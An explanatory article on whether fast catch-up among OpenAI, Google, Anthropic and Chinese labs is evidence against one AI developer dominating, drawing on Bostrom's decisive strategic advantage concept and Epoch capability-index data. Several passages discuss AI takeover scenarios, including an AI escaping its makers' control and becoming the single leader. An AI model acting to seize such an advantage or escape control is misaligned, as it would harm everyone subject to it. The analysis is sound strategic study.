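# Close competition among frontier AI developers, 2022 to 2025, as evidence about whether one developer will dominate

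## What is a single-leader AI outcome, and why does the size of a lead matter?

A single-leader outcome is a future in which one company, one state or one AI system gets so far ahead in artificial intelligence that it could dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when companies were not yet competing to sell general-purpose AI. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others kept matching one another's best models within months, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek followed soon after with models that anyone could download. This appears to be evidence against a runaway leader, but how strong it is depends on exactly how a single-leader outcome is defined.

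The idea also appears in politics. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches the most competent people at most mental work). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this and Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as signs that many Americans now believe a race is on. But a race needs a finishing line. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the contest. The only finishing line they can identify for AI is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

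### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom uses two terms that people often confuse. The older one is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and could control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The definition is very broad, covering a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability). It even covers a shared moral code, provided that enough people adopt it and can enforce it on the rest. All of these would have the power to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that separate states cannot solve.

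The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he asks whether one AI project might gain "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The term describes the project's position, and a singleton is one possible result of using that position.

Bostrom's example is the American nuclear monopoly. He suggests that from 1945 until the first Soviet bomb in 1949, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least have been able to get one. Some people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured threatening or launching a first strike while the monopoly lasted. In 1946 the government proposed a milder option, the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would have taken over nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan, and the monopoly did not lead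 to a singleton.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, doubted that the United States really held that position. The Soviet Union, the commenter argued, had just survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would hardly have collapsed over a few cities. That objection seems fair, and it shows how demanding the standard is. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, makes the same point in general terms. Domination may be much harder than destruction, since the holder might have to be safe from every present and future attack. The advantage is also relative to what everyone else has, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now.

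A singleton can also arise without a decisive advantage, through a treaty or slow convergence on common values. Bostrom thought in 2005 that some kind of singleton was more likely than not in the long run, partly because human societies have kept merging into larger units. A close race between AI companies barely affects that forecast, because it is evidence about only one route to a singleton, in which someone creates it by being far ahead.

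Even on that route, the holder has to choose to use its position. Bostrom explains that human groups have reasons to hold back, including fear of their own members. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the others, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on, so everyone has some reason to keep the existing rules. A single AI agent would not face this problem and might not share the human dislike of large risks, so Bostrom expected a superintelligent holder to be more likely than a human one to take over.

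The alternative to a single-leader outcome is a multipolar one, in which several actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom gives reasons to think a multipolar outcome could still be dangerous. He imagines a future technology that is cheap to attack with and expensive to defend against, such as an engineered microbe. The more independent actors have access to it, the more likely one of them is to use it. A multipolar outcome may also fail to last, because rivals who are roughly level after advanced AI arrives could merge or conquer one another later.

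### Takeoff speed and the size of the lead

A developer can be first without being dominant. Bostrom argued that the gap between the first and second developers depends above all on the speed of "takeoff", his word for the climb from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than all of humanity together. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks at most, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer.

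The value of a lead depends on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff is fast compared with the lead, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it is slow, several projects go through it at the same time, and none is ever far enough ahead to dictate to the others. A six-month lead would matter little in a thirty-year takeoff, because the leader could not do much in six months.

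Bostrom uses a numerical example to show how one project could become dominant in the moderate case, even if its nearest rival starts before it finishes. In the example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before the follower. Each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement, and then only three more months to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month twelve, while the follower won't reach the crossover until month fifteen. Bostrom argues that those three months are enough for the leader to disable its rivals. The result depends on the numbers he chose, but the example does show that two projects can overlap in time and still end up with very different capabilities.

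Why expect the last stretch to be so quick? Bostrom's reasoning rests on a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

"Optimization power" is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and "recalcitrance" is how hard the system is to improve. Before the crossover, the effort comes mostly from people and grows only as fast as a company can hire. After it, the AI supplies most of the effort, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. The system's improvement then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises quickly enough to cancel the effect. Bostrom acknowledges that the equation is only qualitative until somebody can measure intelligence and effort, but he still judged a slow takeoff improbable.

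Diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities to followers, works against the leader. Bostrom compares it to a headwind that slows the cyclist in front but spares those riding close behind. A follower who falls too far behind may no longer be able to use what the leader has found. He noted that rivals in strategic technologies had usually trailed by a few months to a few years. Other writers, among them Paul Christiano in a guest section of Grace's summary, thought diffusion would normally outweigh the leader's advantage, because a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world.

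Researchers disagree about how large a lead one developer would need to dominate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters believe that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. They suggest that if successive levels of AI capability were numbered, an actor at level 30 might be able to overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If they are right, close followers protect against dominance by one developer for as long as they stay close. If the dominance doctrine is right, that protection lasts only until AI does most AI research, and close competition before then is much weaker evidence against dominance than it appears.

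The size of a lead also affects how cautious a developer can be. Bostrom considers a developer whose AI works but needs another six months before its makers can be sure of controlling it. A developer with a year's lead could wait and still be first, but one with a rival two weeks behind would lose first place, quite possibly to someone less careful. The same applies to any safety measure that makes the AI slower or weaker. A close race therefore makes it less likely that one developer will dominate, but for the same reason it makes a cautious developer more likely to fall behind.

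### What a lead is made of

Whether followers can catch up depends partly on what the leader's advantage consists of. Understanding that advantage requires a rough idea of how a company makes a frontier model, which is a model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a vast body of text and training software adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, because it only continues text.

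Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pre-training. Part of it is training the model to imitate good answers to questions. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scores based on human preferences turned raw language models into conversational ones like ChatGPT. Scores based on automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right or code runs, helped to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, found that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training.

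All of this uses compute, the computing power that developers need to train models, test ideas and run the finished product for customers. Rendall and colleagues write in their summary of the field that, for at least a decade, increasing data and computing power has steadily improved the performance of deep learning. Compute also determines how fast research moves, because researchers need it to test whether a new method works.

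An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download and run, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Most claims that one model is "ahead" of another rest on benchmarks. They are useful but imperfect, because developers can tune a model to the test, and a test no longer separates models once they all score nearly full marks.

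Rivals can obtain some of the things that give a developer its lead more easily than others. Ideas can spread through published papers or through engineers who change jobs. Model weights fit on a few disks, so a rival can download them if they are open and may be able to steal them if they are not. Chips are harder to obtain because a rival has to buy, house and power them. Bostrom reasoned in 2017 that if every developer had the same algorithms, the remaining differences between them would come mainly from compute and data. He also thought a single company was more likely to get far ahead through a lucky algorithmic breakthrough than by acquiring most of the world's computing power.

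### One company, one country or one AI system

So far, "leader" could have meant a company, a country or an AI system. Any of these could hold a decisive strategic advantage, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

Most of the record from 2022 to 2025 concerns companies, which have no armies and operate under governments that do. Bostrom separates the people who build a system from the people who control it. His example is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators, under the direction of the US military. He expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff, which could quickly turn a company's lead into a country's.

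A country's lead is the gap between its best model and the best model anywhere else. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American companies, so close competition among them doesn't show whether the United States is two weeks or two years ahead of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses this national gap in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological edge in the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The gap may also affect what governments do before superintelligence exists. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and pausing, with the capability gap and the risk of catastrophe as the main variables. Under some settings, both race even though they expect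 ruin, because each fears the other's head start more. Under others, both would rather pause, and the result depends on whether they trust each other.

The single leader could also be an AI system itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody holds a decisive advantage through an AI they have lost control of, and that a very rapid takeoff makes losing control more likely. The company that wins the race might then lose its advantage to its own AI. However, Grace notes that copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, if different people control different copies and use them for different ends. Bostrom warns that AIs built from the same template could all have the same flaw in their controls, so competition among many developers does not rule out an AI becoming the single leader.

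The record therefore provides the most direct evidence about companies, less direct evidence about countries, and only faint evidence about AI systems that escape human control. Leads may have stayed short because of something lasting in how AI knowledge spreads, which would make it unlikely that any developer will get far enough ahead to dominate. Alternatively, they may have stayed short only because people were still doing most of the research and takeoff, in Bostrom's sense, had not begun.

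## How far apart were the leading companies between 2022 and 2025?

OpenAI's longest lead came early. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it and Google were the only two major developers of language models, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. ChatGPT put OpenAI far ahead with the public, but it is less clear whether OpenAI was also ahead in technology. Google had finished a large model called PaLM by April 2022 but had not released it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimates that PaLM took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT.

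GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, gave OpenAI a clear technical lead. The website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had a rating of 1,322 and Google's had 1,117, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The 205-point gap means that users would prefer OpenAI's answer about three times in four.

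In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra and claimed that it beat GPT-4. However, Stanford HAI points out that Google got its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, with a prompting technique that other developers had not used, so the comparison was unfair. Firmer evidence of a match came in early 2024. Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February, Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March, and the start-up Inflection released a model of roughly GPT-4's standard on 7 March. By Epoch AI's scoring, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the original GPT-4 after 338 days and Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, after 356. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in the meantime, and Epoch has no score for the November 2023 update, so Google and Anthropic may have needed slightly longer to match OpenAI's best model.

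### How Epoch turns many tests into one score

Comparing GPT-4 with the models of late 2025 is difficult because no single test suits both. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, or stop separating the best models, within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which comes from item response theory, a technique exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch owns and runs the index independently.

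The index describes each model by one number, its capability, and each benchmark by two, its difficulty and its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a single formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. For example, Epoch gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks), but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

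Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores themselves. It starts with a large table of models' benchmark scores, and a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the table. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. If they do well on the old one and badly on the new one, the new one must be harder, and Epoch can then compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with a model tested only on the new one.

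The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

### Nine leads and how long they lasted

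The table below lists nine models that had the highest score in Epoch AI's data when they came out, and shows how long another company took to release a closed model that scored as high. Scores are as of May 2026.

| Leading model | Release | ECI | First closed rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 125.96 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 338 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 15 February 2024 | 127.78 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 88 |
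| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 128.91 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 142.83 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 145.07 | o3 (OpenAI) | 22 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147.27 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
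| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |

The median lead was 84 days, and only GPT-4 went unmatched for more than four months. The biggest jump came with OpenAI's reasoning models. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4o scored 9.3% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while o1 scored 74.4% at nearly six times the cost. Even so, Google had a model that scored higher than o1 just over three months later.

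Two pairs of models scored too close together for these scores to show which model in each pair is better. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out on 9 July 2025 and scored 147.43, only 0.16 points above o3. In Epoch AI's formula, a difference of that size would raise the expected score on ARC-AGI from about 59.7% to 60.5%. Epoch AI's range of plausible values runs from 144.19 to 154.26 for o3 and from 144.38 to 154.25 for Grok 4, so each range is about sixty times as wide as the gap between the two scores. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are 0.27 points apart, and their ranges both run from roughly 151 to 161. Overlapping ranges don't prove a tie, because a new fit tends to move similar models together and some of the uncertainty is therefore shared.

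The order of close rivals can also change when Epoch adds data and refits the index. In its October 2025 scores, o3 had 144.16, Grok 4 had 145.77 and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 146.12. On those scores, Google was the first to match o3, after 50 days, rather than xAI after 84. By May 2026, the same version of Gemini had slipped just below o3. It is safe to say that two companies reached o3's level by early July 2025, but the exact day and which company was first depend on how the index is fitted.

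Matching a particular model is also easier than taking first place. OpenAI had released a stronger version of o3, called o3-pro, on 10 June 2025, and its score of 148.13 was higher than Grok 4's. By the time Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November, OpenAI had led the May 2026 ranking for 216 consecutive days by replacing its own models. Between GPT-4's release and the end of 2025, OpenAI held first place for roughly four-fifths of the time, Google for about an eighth and Anthropic for the rest. The October scores would also give Google part of the summer of 2025. On either set of scores, OpenAI was usually in first place, although no lead was long after GPT-4.

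OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Developing a frontier model takes months, so GPT-5.2 must have been well under way by then, and OpenAI almost certainly did not copy Google's model in 23 days. Leads this short are better evidence that several companies were making similar progress at the same time than that they could quickly imitate one another. A company can also have a capability well before it releases it. OpenAI announced o3 and opened it to safety testers on 20 December 2024, almost four months before it went on general sale. Grok 4 matched it 201 days after that announcement.

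### Small lags and large gaps

The table measures the distance between companies in days. A follower's *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the two at one moment. When progress is fast, a follower with a short lag can still be well behind in ability.

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.83 and Google's highest-scoring model, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.31. The gap of 7.5 points was larger than GPT-4's lead of 6.4 points over Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, it would mean that o1 could do tasks nearly three times as long. But OpenAI had only passed Google's December level on 12 September, with o1-preview, so Google was less than four months behind. By the end of 2025 the gap had shrunk to 0.7 points, with OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.2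 Pro, at 154.19 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.45.

Anthropic was a little further behind on this measure. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, scored 149.89, about the level GPT-5 reached in August and 3.6 points below Gemini 3 Pro. However, a general score can hide strength in one field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates models' scores using only coding, mathematics or cybersecurity tests, and the results depend on which benchmarks are included.

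The leading companies were close in early 2024, OpenAI pulled away with reasoning models, and Google had drawn level again by the end of 2025, so the gap did not shrink steadily. Judging by this record, another new method that produced a jump of the same size would probably open a real but temporary gap.

### The Stanford figures

The best-known statistics on convergence, from Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, show a steadier narrowing. The difference between the first- and tenth-ranked models on Arena fell from 11.9% in the previous year's edition to 5.4% in early 2025, and the difference between the first and second fell from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024. The AI Index concludes that this supports a 2023 prediction that AI companies "lack a technological moat" against rivals.

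These percentages are hard to interpret because they are percentages of a rating whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would make the percentages much smaller without changing anything about the models. Converting them to points and then to votes is more informative. With the top model at 1,385, a difference of 5.4% is about 70 points, which means that users would prefer the first model to the tenth about 60% of the time. A difference of 0.7% is about 10 points, which means a nearly even split.

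Arena also measures something different from the ECI. The 2025 edition had Google first in February 2025 with 1,385 and OpenAI second with 1,366, although OpenAI's o1 was then more than 6 points ahead of every Google model on the ECI. This is probably because Arena's users mostly ask ordinary questions and vote for the answer they like, whereas many of the ECI's benchmarks are hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, where reasoning models had their advantage. The style of answers also affects Arena ratings. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition used ratings that correct for style, and these put o1 first among American models in February 2025, with 1,405.

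By March 2026 the top four companies on Arena were within 25 points of one another: Anthropic had 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. These scores imply that users would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. This is evidence that the products had become hard to tell apart in everyday use, but weaker evidence that the companies were equally close on the hardest work, which matters more to whether one of them might dominate.

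### How tests can hide a gap

A saturated test makes unequal models look equal. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines this problem across 60 benchmarks. Under Epoch's formula, a rise in capability from 145 to 150 adds about 24 percentage points to the expected score on ARC-AGI. A rise from 160 to 165 adds only about 3, because the model already answers more than 95% of the questions correctly.

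Faulty questions can lower a test's ceiling further. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to solve problems in real software projects, was for a time the standard coding test that companies routinely quoted when they released a model. OpenAI recommended giving it up in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the test, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Two models that both scored 80% were therefore close to the highest score they could reach by solving the problems themselves, and one might have been much better than the other. OpenAI also found material from the test in models' training data, so some models may have remembered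 solutions instead of working them out. OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later reported that scores on it had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so it may not stay useful for long either.

Selective publication also makes public leaderboards less reliable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on Arena and then publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance would typically have put the highest rating about two standard deviations above the average. Selective publication can therefore make a company that is behind look level, or a level company look ahead, so it doesn't always make the gap between companies look smaller.

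The ECI avoids some of these problems. Hard benchmarks carry more information about the top models than saturated ones do, and Epoch AI leaves out Arena-style ratings. Epoch AI also runs its own tests to limit the effect of companies publishing only their best results. The index still can't fully correct for developers who tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and a model's place depends on which tests exist. These limitations don't undermine the broad pattern of leads lasting a few months, because companies whose models were clearly behind one season's leader had models clearly ahead of it two or three seasons later. They do weaken claims of exact parity, because the tests may not be hard enough to show which of two models with the same score is better.

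### Who stayed in the leading group

Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held first place on Epoch AI's index between GPT-4's release and the end of 2025. xAI was the only newcomer to come close. Musk founded it in March 2023, and a little over two years later its Grok 4 model matched OpenAI's o3. To do this, xAI needed one of the largest training runs in the world. Epoch estimates, with low confidence, that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5.

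Several other companies fell behind. In March 2024 Inflection reached GPT-4's level using, by its own account, only 40% of the computing resources. Two weeks later Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models, and hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Inflection continued as a separate company without them. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, which scored 135.43, almost 12 points behind o3.

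Meta is the most striking case, because it had far more money than either. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.05 on the ECI, within a point of the best model available. Nine months later its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.13, which was 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro and also below OpenAI's o1-preview, released the previous September. Critics accused Meta of tuning special versions for the leaderboard and perhaps of training on test questions, which it denied. Stanford HAI describes Meta's Arena rating as flat from early 2025, and by March 2026 it was 168 points behind Anthropic's. A month later Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.11 on the ECI, less than 3 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

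Meta's fall and recovery suggest that money and computing power did not guarantee a place at the front. But Meta was able to recover after falling a generation behind, which one would not expect if the leaders' advantage were compounding. Only three or four companies stayed at parity in these years, and diffusion was not enough for the rest to keep up.

In Epoch AI's scores for May 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still led. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored 159.35, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.18. The 0.45-point gap between Google and Anthropic is far too small to rank them. OpenAI's lead of 2.7 points over Google is larger, but the ranges of plausible values for all three models overlap. Meta and xAI were within about 5 points of the top score.

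## How far behind were open-weight and Chinese models?

The three companies that held first place are all American, and none of them publishes the weights of its best models. Developers of open-weight models and Chinese developers, two overlapping groups, followed them. A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, measured the lag for all open models and separately for Chinese ones. The two lags were nearly the same from July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, onward. Before that, the Chinese models were noticeably further behind.

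Estimates of the lag range from about two months to about a year. Much of that spread comes from using different tests and counting the months in different ways.

### Epoch AI's estimates

In late 2024 Time magazine reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. The main example was Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the original GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. OpenAI had meanwhile moved on to reasoning models such as o1, which beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points in an early Epoch AI comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

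By October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a much shorter lag, an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). It plotted the best closed and best open scores on its capabilities index (ECI) over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. The gap in score averaged 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September.

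In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of that year and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model then available was not significantly better. To test for significance, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits.

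The lag grew to six months when Epoch AI applied a stricter rule that required the open model's own score to be higher. The longer figure fits the rest of Epoch's data better, because the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months. For example, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.60, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

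### Different ways to count a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

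These figures give each model's lag on the day it was released, when the lag is shortest. It then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. An average over a whole period, like Epoch's of May 2026, includes the days after release, so it tends to be longer than a release-day figure.

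Estimates for a single model can also differ widely. Llama 3.1 405B was 16 months behind in Epoch's 2024 report, 71 days behind in Raschka's chart and level with the best closed model in Epoch's October 2025 index. The first two figures are compatible because they count from different releases. Epoch's report counted from the release of GPT-4, whose level Llama reached. Raschka's chart counted from the release of GPT-4o, when closed models first reached a higher level that Llama also reached. In the October 2025 index, Llama scored about 2 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch treated as a tie.

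The 17-benchmark study counts all such milestones. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the lag between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. An open model can also be the first to cross a threshold that a closed model crossed much earlier. Kimi K2.5 did this on one benchmark, where the measured lag was about ten months even though the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

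All these lags are backward-looking. They start from an existing open model and measure how old its level of ability is. A forward-looking lag starts from today's best closed model and measures how long an open model will take to match it. A government would need the forward-looking figure to know how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, but nobody can measure it in advance. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka used and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, so the time open models would take to gain the last 31 points was still unknown. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, the backward-looking lag may be a poor guide to how long open models will need to catch up.

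### Public and private tests

In 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the study's nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on its eight private ones, whose questions are not on the internet. The study counted months the same way for both sets of benchmarks, so the counting method cannot explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests. This may be partly accidental, because test questions can end up in the training data, but a developer can also build training exercises that resemble a well-known benchmark. The study suggests that the gap on real tasks is probably larger still, since the big closed developers have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores. This is plausible, but the study presents it as speculation.

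American companies also report flattering scores for their own models. SPAR Research compared developers' self-reported scores with independent scores for the same models and found the developers' figures 5 percentage points higher on average. The difference between American and Chinese developers was not statistically significant.

Private tests have their own problem, which can make open models look worse than they are. People who run private benchmarks do not want to send their questions to the model's developer, so they often pay another company to host the open model and promise not to keep the data. Hosts sometimes set a model up incorrectly, which can lower its scores in ways that are hard to notice. Closed models do not have this problem because they run on their developers' own servers.

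Closed developers also have more access to some "private" tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The organisers of ARC-AGI send its semi-private questions to closed developers' servers during testing. If either test has leaked into training, closed models will have crossed its thresholds too early, making the lag look too long. For these reasons, the estimate of 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high. It still seems closer to the truth than 4 to 6 months, because a separate evaluation that avoided the hosting problem reached a similar figure.

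### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

That evaluation came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with results that put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI ran the model on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond result.

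To combine its tests, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory, the technique behind the ECI. Epoch gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, whereas CAISI's version gives each individual task a difficulty and leaves out the slopes. The probability p that a model with capability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one system's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, δ, and leaves e raised to the difference in their capabilities, θ. Using this formula therefore means assuming that the ratio of two systems' odds is the same on every task. CAISI scales its published ratings so that a system rated 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of success.

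GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, had a rating of 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap gave GPT-5.5 about 12 times DeepSeek's odds. The ratio of their success rates is smaller and depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek solves a task 10% of the time, the formula predicts 58% for GPT-5.5, and if DeepSeek solves it half the time, the prediction is 93%. If DeepSeek solves it 97% of the time, the prediction is 99.7%, and a test made up of such tasks would barely separate the two models.

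The table gives CAISI's results for the three models. Developers cannot download ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set or PortBench.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
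| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (research and olympiad problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
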